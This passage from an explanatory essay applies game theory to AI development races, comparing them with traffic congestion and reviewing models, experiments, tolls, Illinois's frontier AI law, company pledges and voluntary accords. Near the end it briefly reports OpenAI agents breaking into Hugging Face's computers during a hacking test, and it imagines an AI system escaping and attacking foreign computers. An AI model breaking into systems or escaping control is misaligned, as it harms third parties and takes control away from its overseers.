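A narrow lead is dangerous because the leader can't slow down without risking its lead. Enmity adds to the danger by making the team behind more willing to gamble. With half enmity and a lead of 0.3, the race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the other team. If both took full care, they would get 1 and 0.5, so both would prefer an agreement to do so. With full enmity, the team behind gets nothing whether the leader wins or disaster strikes, so it has no reason to make an agreement.

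### When would two states race?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, set out a simpler model that shows exactly when a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model has these assumptions:

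- Exactly one country will develop AGI first. It gets A, and the other gets B.
- If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is below 50%.
- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war.
- Both countries know all of this and agree on the numbers.

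A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. Its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it pays c. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When c is larger than the expected gain, the race becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoffs of a stag hunt. The table uses invented numbers, with x at 25%.

| First (A) | Second (B) | Shared cost (c) | T | R | P | S | Game |
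|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 | Stag hunt |
| 100 | 70 | 10 | 82.5 | 85 | 75 | 67.5 | Stag hunt |

The last row shows that racing can lose its appeal even if it gets no more dangerous. If the country that comes second can soon copy or buy the technology, being first is worth less, and neither country wants to accelerate alone.

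A larger c reduces greed (T − R) but leaves fear (P − S) unchanged. With A at 100 and B at 20, fear is 20 whatever c is, because one country's acceleration already imposes the whole cost on both. Both countries accelerating therefore remains an equilibrium even if c is enormous, which is hard to believe. The game could change again if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose c is 10 when one country accelerates and 35 when both do. P falls to 25, less than the 30 a country gets by staying at the baseline pace while the other accelerates, and the prisoner's dilemma in the first row becomes a game of chicken.

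Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round, and suppose each country answers any acceleration by accelerating for ever, as in the Grim strategy. If the countries' returns along the way don't depend on their pace, a country that accelerates first gets T if AGI arrives at once and P if it arrives later. Holding back is at least as good when

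p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the usual threshold for repeated games, with p in place of δ. The threshold is 10/20 in the first row of the table, so the countries can sustain cooperation only if AGI is no more than 50% likely to arrive before the other side can respond. Cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer, because a country that has already won has less to fear from retaliation. Cooperation also requires each country to notice when the other speeds up.

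Repeated play helps less in another RAND model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding repeated play, destabilising new weapons or the chance to strike first makes the competition worse. Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

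### Is it a problem of trust?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the AI race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. According to the summary of their reasoning in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a race greatly increases the chance of a war between great powers or a loss of control over AI, so restraint by both sides is the only rational strategy for a state.

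In the RAND model, this means that c is larger than the expected gain from accelerating alone. The countries would still need to trust each other. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 25%, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of the other holding back is above 20/c, which is 67% when c is 30 and 33% when c is 60. Better ways to check what a rival is doing could therefore end the race, though they wouldn't be enough on their own in a prisoner's dilemma.

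Roussel and colleagues' own model, in a preprint from May 2026, has room for both diagnoses. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field, or pause to make development as safe as possible. The result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
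- The cost of lost control, C, measures how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more there is, the less a lead or a faster pace improves a state's chance of winning.

These quantities determine which of four regions the states are in:

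| Region | Stable outcome | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | The fear of a rival's win outweighs the fear of catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each will pause only if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader can afford caution, while the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it |

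Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model's units). A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time by Roussel and colleagues' formulas. They assume a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. When C is 1, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57, which is more than the 0.5 each state gets if both pause. The next table gives the other payoffs.

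| Cost of lost control (C) | T | R | P | S | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption (a prisoner's dilemma) |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust (a stag hunt) |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Safe Harmony |

The borders are at about 1.6 and 8.9. So for equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, the prisoner's dilemma ends once losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the dilemma ends at about 0.8 times. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect.

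One state's lead can change the game even if the danger stays the same. Suppose C is 2. Equal rivals are in the Trust region. If one state is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both act alike, it would still pause if the other did. But the follower now prefers to race whatever the leader does, so the leader races too, and they are in Preemption. This isn't a true prisoner's dilemma, because only the follower is tempted to exploit the other's restraint. If the lead grows until the leader would win 88% of the time when both act alike, they move to Subversion. The leader then does better by pausing, while the follower races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

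There is some reason to doubt the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%, while typical forecasts for extinction alone are around 5%. None of these figures measures how much risk a race adds compared with a pause, which is assumed to be perfectly safe in the model. The 15% also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If it is 5% instead, racing is safer but gains less speed, and the prisoner's dilemma holds until C is about 2.9.

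It isn't clear what value real governments assign to C. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes for AI safety. But public worry doesn't necessarily change what a government is willing to give up. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely. This affiliation is a reason to look closely at the paper's assumptions, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

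### Is the race worth winning?

The usual argument for racing is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, and it shouldn't be a rival. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This argument is about S, the payoff for holding back alone. It could be right even if both countries would prefer an enforceable pause, so it doesn't settle whether they should try to agree on one.

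A bolder argument is that speed itself makes the world safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on this. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, and that a faster and more transparent race would shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI gets more capable.

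If Kreps is right, the cost c could be negative in the RAND model. When A is 100, B is 20 and c is −10, each country gets 70 if both accelerate and 60 if neither does. The race is then a deadlock, and an agreement to slow down would hurt both countries. But Abraham and colleagues call a negative cost implausible for AGI. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, and racing countries have good reasons to keep secrets.

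Others doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage. James Fearon, in the same collection as Kreps, argues that AGI wouldn't let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would need to find and destroy almost all of the rival's weapons, or intercept them once launched, with a system it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts also expect spies to erode any lead.

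These doubts make the prize smaller, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as in the last row of the RAND example. A lead that spies soon erase is like a gap in the next lane that closes just after a driver moves into it. But states act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared, even if mistakenly, that the rival would soon be able to disarm it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he thinks the prize is very large.

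Rendall and colleagues argue that racing endangers the United States because China might win, the competition might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI altogether. They also write that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could start the race it fears by acting as though China had already joined. Alibaba's plan is evidence against their view of China, but the Chinese government's priorities may differ from one company's.

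### What happened when people played a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a game with known payoffs. The game closely resembles the one that Pham and colleagues gave to language models. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. The main analyses cover 338 people, including one who dropped out partway through.

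Each person ran an imaginary company and raced against one other person. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw what the other had chosen. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5. The players also earned points in each round:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
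| **You choose unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the points if they tied. But the winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. Only they faced this risk, which was the share of their choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60% group who chose unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

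Within one round, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6, which makes it a deadlock.

The setback can change this over the whole race. If both players always choose safe, they tie and each expects 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points. If both always choose unsafe, each would have 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 points but keeps them only if there is no setback, so with a maximum risk of r, each expects 68(1 − r) points. This is less than 59 when r is above about 13% (1 − 59/68).

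If one player always chooses unsafe and the other always chooses safe, the unsafe player's expected payoff is 121.6(1 − r) and the safe player's is 5.4. The table shows these payoffs for the three groups in the experiment and for a risk of 30%, which Fernández Domingos and Han didn't test.

| Maximum risk (r) | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
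| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

If players had to choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma for risks between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three groups would have been in one. But a player could also be unsafe just once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who does this against a rival who always chooses safe wins by half a step, with a setback risk of only 6.7%. This strategy is worth about 103 points, compared with 59 for always choosing safe. Being slightly less careful than a careful rival is much more tempting than always being unsafe, so Fernández Domingos and Han find that always choosing safe isn't an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

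They then looked at strategies that start with one choice and then copy the rival's last move. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they compared was to start safe and then copy. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who does this stays half a step behind for the rest of the race. She loses, but at this level of risk she is better off losing, because only the winner risks a setback.

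Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general taste for risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups.

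The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for the players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 69% of the people in the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

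People tended to follow a rival's unsafe move. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, among players who had just chosen safe and were about level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe were roughly 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so. The figure was only 1.3 in the analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs taking more risks throughout, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

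The evidence that falling behind made people less safe, the idea behind the paper's title, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe next, but this was significant only when the analysis included their first-round choice. The pattern disappeared among people who had just chosen unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these results shows that one move caused the next.

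The experiment gives some reason to think that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals, and little reason to think that a higher risk of failure stops it. The results may apply less to companies, since the players were online volunteers competing for £2. Each setback also hurt only the player who had it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when the risks they take endanger others.

### Where the traffic comparison holds

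A driver who weaves between lanes and a developer that cuts its safety testing both benefit while others bear part of the harm. The comparison is useful for explaining how sensible choices can produce a bad result, but it is a less reliable guide to what would help.

One difference from traffic is the number of players. In a jam of 100 cars, a driver bears almost none of the harm she causes and can't influence many of the other drivers. Models of AI races usually have two players, like the example of two companies with 50 cars each. A state in the RAND model bears the full cost c itself if it accelerates, so a large enough danger would give it a selfish reason to hold back. But a real race may have several states and many companies, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a pause harder to achieve.

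AI developers also face the same rivals repeatedly, so they can respond to what others did last time. Drivers usually can't, because they are surrounded by strangers. However, outsiders may not know that a company has skipped a test, while other drivers can see a car weave. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often inaccurate. A race to AGI may also end when somebody wins, whereas there will be another rush hour tomorrow. The two fleets could cooperate if each gave the next rush hour at least 22% of the weight it gave this one. In the RAND example, the countries need at least a 50% chance that the race will continue for another round.

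Drivers at the front of a jam may prefer that everyone weaves, because little of the delay reaches them, but in Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that is behind has more reason to take risks. A pause that keeps everyone in their current position suits the leader much better than the follower, who would have only a 12% chance of winning in the example above. Telling all drivers to stay in their lanes is much easier to defend than such a pause, because a place in a traffic jam isn't worth very much.

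The largest difference may be the harm to people who aren't playing. Traffic also harms bystanders, such as residents who breathe the fumes, but most of the lost time falls on the drivers. Most of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China, and an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Suppose the shared loss of 10 in the RAND example also falls on each of eight other countries. If both racers accelerate, they lose 10 each and the others lose 80 in total, so the racers bear a fifth of the harm.

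People outside the race could also gain from it, for instance if faster progress brings new medicines sooner. But they have no say in how much risk the racers take on their behalf. If the two racing countries were in a deadlock, like the two fleets of 30 cars, neither country would have a self-interested reason to slow down.

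## What has made drivers and AI developers hold back?

Drivers and AI developers hurry partly because other people bear much of the harm. A toll can make a driver pay for the delay she causes, and meeting the same person again can give her a reason to return a favour. An agreement that both sides can check lets them cooperate without having to trust each other. All three have worked on drivers, at least in experiments. AI developers have faced small fines so far, and most of their promises are voluntary. The clearest pauses of 2026 came after incidents with the companies' own systems.

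### A toll equal to the harm

In the jam with 100 drivers, weaving saves a driver 60 seconds and delays each of the other 99 by a second. A toll equal to that harm is (N − 1)c, or 99 seconds' worth of money. At $25 an hour, the toll is about 69 cents, while the minute she saves is worth only 42 cents to her. In seconds, the toll lowers T from 60 to −39 and P from −39 to −138 but leaves R at 0 and S at −99, so staying in lane becomes her dominant move.

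Any toll above 60 seconds would stop these drivers, but the exact level matters when drivers differ. Suppose a surgeon is late for an operation, and weaving is worth 120 seconds of an ordinary driver's time to her. With a toll of 99 seconds she pays and weaves, which is better because she gains more than the others lose. A toll of 200 seconds would stop her, while a toll of 61 would let through a driver who gains only 80 seconds and delays the others by 99. Whoever sets the toll therefore needs to know how much harm weaving does, but not why anyone is in a hurry. If c falls to 0.1 seconds in light traffic, the toll falls to 9.9 seconds, and drivers can go on changing lanes.

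Ji, Ramezani and Levinson (2023), in *Pricing lane changes*, simulated tolls of this kind. They first fitted a model of lane changing to recordings from two Californian highways, in which drivers weigh higher speed against the risk of a crash. It correctly predicted what both the lane changer and the driver behind would do in more than 87% of the cases they had held back for testing. They then simulated half an hour of traffic on a 640-metre stretch of highway under two tolls, both of which also paid drivers who gave way:

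- The local toll was different for each pair of drivers. It moved their selfish choices towards the outcome that was best for the two of them together.
- The global toll was the same for everyone who changed lanes at the same time and place, and aimed to stop drivers moving into lanes that were already fuller.

The table shows the results in heavy traffic, with 2,000 vehicles per lane per hour.

| | Local toll | Global toll |
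|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | −26.5% | −6.2% |
| Total travel time | −20.1% | −24.3% |
| Near-collisions | −81.5% | −83.4% |
| Charged to lane changers | $1,091 | $702 |
| Paid to drivers who gave way | $558 | $516 |

The global toll saved more time, although it prevented far fewer lane changes. This fits the earlier simulations, in which some lane changing helped traffic, so a toll that discouraged every lane change could do harm. At 1,500 vehicles per lane per hour, neither toll changed travel time much, though both still reduced near-collisions.

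The model assumed that drivers would respond to the toll and that they knew each other's payoffs, which real drivers don't. Ji and colleagues' example payoffs for heavy traffic also look more like the game of chicken than a prisoner's dilemma. If the driver behind refuses to yield, the lane changer gets 6 by staying put and 2 by cutting in. If the lane changer cuts in, the driver behind gets 5 by yielding and 2 by refusing. Ji and colleagues mark the outcome where both push ahead as the equilibrium, but either driver would do better by backing down. In a game like this, a toll helps mainly by settling who gives way.

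### What happened in New York

New York has charged drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since January 2025. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program* (2025), the charge for a car is $9 a day at peak times. For taxis and ride-hailing cars, it is $0.75 or $1.50 a trip.

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to estimate how fast traffic would have moved without the charge. They found that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%, a little less than their early estimate of 15%. The MTA, the transport authority that receives the money, reports in *ICYMI* (2026) that weekday speeds were only 4% higher than in 2024, and that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. Both speed figures may be right,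 because the MTA compared 2025 with 2024, and traffic might have slowed further without the charge.

Their accounts of pollution are harder to reconcile. The MTA cites a Cornell University study in which fine-particle pollution in the zone fell by 22%, while Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality.

People who didn't pay got most of the time savings, because traffic also sped up outside the zone, especially on roads that lead to it, and far more trips take place outside the zone than inside it. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook and colleagues estimated that drivers gained at least $14.3 million a week, before counting any benefit from the money raised. In *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) estimate that total ambulance travel times also fell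 by 63 to 70 seconds, or about 5–6%.

Drivers who pay the charge may still be worse off. The NBER summary suggests that a commuter could save a little over 10 hours a year. If she drives in on 240 days, she pays $2,160, or roughly $200 for each hour saved. Few people value their time that highly, so whether she gains depends on how the revenue is spent. The MTA collected more than $550 million after costs in the first year and is spending it on public transport. A charge can make a city better off overall while some of its drivers lose, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma every player does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

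The charge also doesn't match the harm done. A driver who has paid $9 can drive around the zone all day at no extra cost. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the charge falls much more heavily on private cars than on taxis and ride-hailing, although private cars make up a minority of the zone's traffic. A taxi passenger pays a fraction of what a private driver pays for causing the same delay.

### Fines and audits for AI developers

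Laws for AI developers mostly set rules and impose fines for breaking them, because nobody can measure the harm from one skipped safety test the way a regulator can measure how much one more car slows traffic.

Illinois passed the strictest American state law on frontier AI in July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law is the first in the country to make large AI developers hire independent auditors. It applies to companies that train models above a certain size and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and have an auditor check its compliance with the plan every year. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California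 and New York have similar laws without the audit requirement.

These fines are probably much smaller than the harm they are meant to prevent. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose a company skips a test that its plan requires, and this adds a 1% chance of $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, over three times the largest fine of $3 million, and the company pays the fine only if the state finds out. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $3 million every two days or so. If skipping the test lets it release a model a week before a rival, the fine alone may not stop it, though lawsuits or angry customers might.

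The company also writes the plan it has to follow. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the plan must cover subjects such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft, but the company chooses its own thresholds. It can change the plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises more has more promises it could break, so the law could encourage companies to promise less instead of being more careful.

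The audits may restrain developers more than the fines do. Auditors can see unredacted documents, they can't have a financial interest in the company, and their fee can't depend on what they find. The company must publish the report with only sensitive parts removed, and it could lose customers and staff if the report finds that it broke its own rules. But the company can stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents, and Latham & Watkins expect few firms to be qualified for the work at first. Nobody will know how well the system works until the first audits, which are more than a year away.

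OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, the Daily Herald reported. Players in a prisoner's dilemma should want a rule like this, because it restrains their rivals as well as themselves. But companies might also support a rule that burdens them little or burdens smaller rivals more. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Corporate support is therefore only weak evidence that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

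### How people learn to take turns

People who keep meeting can sometimes learn to hold back without a toll. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues asked pairs of people to choose between a freeway and a side road at least 300 times in a row. The table shows the points each person gets in a round, with your own first.

| | Other takes the freeway | Other takes the side road |
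|---|---|---|
| **You take the freeway** | 0, 0 | 300, −100 |
| **You take the side road** | −100, 300 | −200, −200 |

In a single round, the freeway is the dominant choice, so both players take it and get nothing. A single round isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because both players would get even less if they both took the side road. But if they take turns on the freeway, each gets 300 in one round and −100 in the next, an average of 100. Over many rounds, then, taking turns corresponds to mutual cooperation and always taking the freeway corresponds to defection.

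Of the 24 pairs, 17 learned to take turns and kept it up, though learning usually took them a long time. Most players averaged close to zero in the first 50 rounds, and not many averaged 100 until towards the end. One pair that Helbing and colleagues describe began taking turns steadily after about 220 rounds.

It takes so long because somebody has to go first. A player who tries the side road loses 100 points, and gains from it only if the other player understands the offer and returns it. Most players found the pattern by accident. If they change roads in shares r₁ and r₂ of the rounds, the average wait until they happen to swap roads is

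2/(r₁r₂).

If two players each change roads in 20% of rounds, they can expect to wait 50 rounds for a swap. If each changes in only 5%, the expected wait is 800 rounds, much longer than the experiment. With four players who each change in 20% of rounds, it is almost 1,700. Even then, one swap is often not enough, because either player can go back to the freeway and profit from the other's next turn on the side road.

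When two pairs who had already learned to take turns played together as a group of four, they always cooperated quickly, but groups that included inexperienced players found it much harder. Helbing and colleagues had also helped all the players by telling them that everyone could average 100 points by varying their choices. This hint made players change roads 75% more often than players who weren't told.

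Drivers on a real highway rarely meet the same person twice. Zimmermann, Schopf and colleagues (2018), in *Carrot and stick*, tested whether a visible reputation could replace repeated meetings. They put 39 people in a driving simulator, in cars that mostly drove themselves, and told them to be fast. Sometimes a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle in the next lane asked them to open a gap. Opening the gap delayed the participant by about 1 second and saved the other driver at least 11.

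Suppose two drivers each face this choice once and each need a gap once. If both make room, each gains 10 seconds. If neither does, they gain nothing. If only one does, she loses a second and the other gains 11. These payoffs (T = 11, R = 10, P = 0 and S = −1) form a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting gains a driver only one second. Under the formula for repeated games, drivers could sustain cooperation if they gave future encounters just 1/11, or 9%, of the weight they gave this one.

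The drivers accepted 67% of requests when they had no record of past behaviour. When the display showed how cooperative each driver had recently been, they accepted 86%, and 97% if the driver asking had a good record. Each driver also knew that refusing would damage her own record. The other cars in the simulator were programs that reliably returned favours, and real drivers might be less fair. But the experiment suggests that strangers can reciprocate if they can see how others have behaved.

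### Promises that depend on rivals

Reciprocity should be easier for AI companies, which keep facing the same few rivals, but their record is mixed.

Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

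This change makes sense for a company that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, because if it pauses while its rivals carry on, it gets S, the sucker's payoff. But the new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on whether its rivals also pause, so it isn't reciprocity. When two level companies both follow this rule, neither pauses, even if both would prefer to pause together. If each instead promised to pause whenever the other did, they could both stop, although they would still need a way to begin the pause.

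In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

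This looks a little like the turn-taking experiment, in which one player made an offer and the other returned it. But Anthropic's offer was a much smaller sacrifice than a trip on the side road, because letting in evaluators doesn't slow a company down unless it acts on what they find. Neither company promised to slow down if the other did, which would be a much bigger one.

Other companies may also decline to take part. Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security worries. Separate decisions may be enough if each company can judge the danger correctly and would bear most of the harm itself, but each has too little reason to wait if much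 of the harm would fall on other people.

### What each side needs to see

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a direct trade between drivers. The driver who wanted a gap offered 4 to 12 points for it, and the driver who opened it received 3 to 9. Drivers accepted 87% of these offers, about the same share as when they could see reputations. Such a deal is easy to check because the points arrive at once and both drivers can see whether the gap opens.

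Two AI companies that agreed to slow down would find it much harder to check on each other. Each would need to know at least four things about the other:

- how much computing power it is using to train new models
- what its most capable models can do, including those it hasn't released
- how much it uses those models to speed up its own research
- whether its safeguards are still in place.

Releases alone would be a poor guide to whether an AI company is holding back, because it could stop releasing models and keep training better ones in private.

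Imperfect checks can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to cooperate, and an inspector has a probability d of catching a defector early enough for the other player to defect too. Ann's expected payoff is 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d, if she defects and 3 if she cooperates, so she gains nothing by defecting if d is at least 0.5. False alarms make the agreement harder to sustain. If the inspector wrongly accuses Ann 10% of the time when she cooperates, and both players then defect, her expected payoff from cooperating falls to 2.8. The inspector would then have to catch at least 55% of defections to remove her incentive to defect.

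Most importantly, the inspector must catch cheating early. The Illinois audits happen once a year, so a rival might learn about a broken promise long after it mattered. Companies must report the most serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but those reports are confidential. The rule also leaves out many near misses. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or the incident falls under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice problems much sooner, but rivals could rely on them only if the evaluators were allowed to tell outsiders what they saw.

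Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. If two AI companies agree to delay their next models, their customers wait longer for better products, much as if the companies had agreed to limit supply. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding among engineers by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

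Companies have safer ways to restrain themselves. Each can make its own promise without asking for one in return, as Anthropic did with its evaluators. American law also generally allows rivals to lobby the government together for a rule that would bind them all. Such a rule would also cover companies that would never have joined an agreement.

### Voluntary accords and binding rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

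If the companies are in a stag hunt, the accord might be enough, because a public promise makes each company more confident that the others will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would help only if a company would lose more by publicly breaking its promise than it would gain by hurrying.

Amodei had asked for much stronger rules in June, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Trump had recently set up a voluntary government review of new models, and Amodei wanted tests to be mandatory. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own research, Axios reported. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also called for binding audits. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules too, in September, according to Reuters.

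A government that can block a release changes the payoffs far more than one that can only impose a fine of $3 million. A company that skips a test might lose all the profit from a model, so it has less to gain by hurrying. But if the test missed the main danger, every company could pass it and carry on racing.

National rules don't bind foreign rivals, so a government may worry that restraint at home will help another country win. In September, the United States announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

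An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the United States could explain that it was an accident. But neither country can use the channel to check how fast the other is training new models, and neither has agreed to slow down. Trump said in the same week that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

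### Pauses that didn't wait for rivals

If hurrying were always an AI developer's dominant move, no developer would stop on its own. OpenAI did so twice in two months.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

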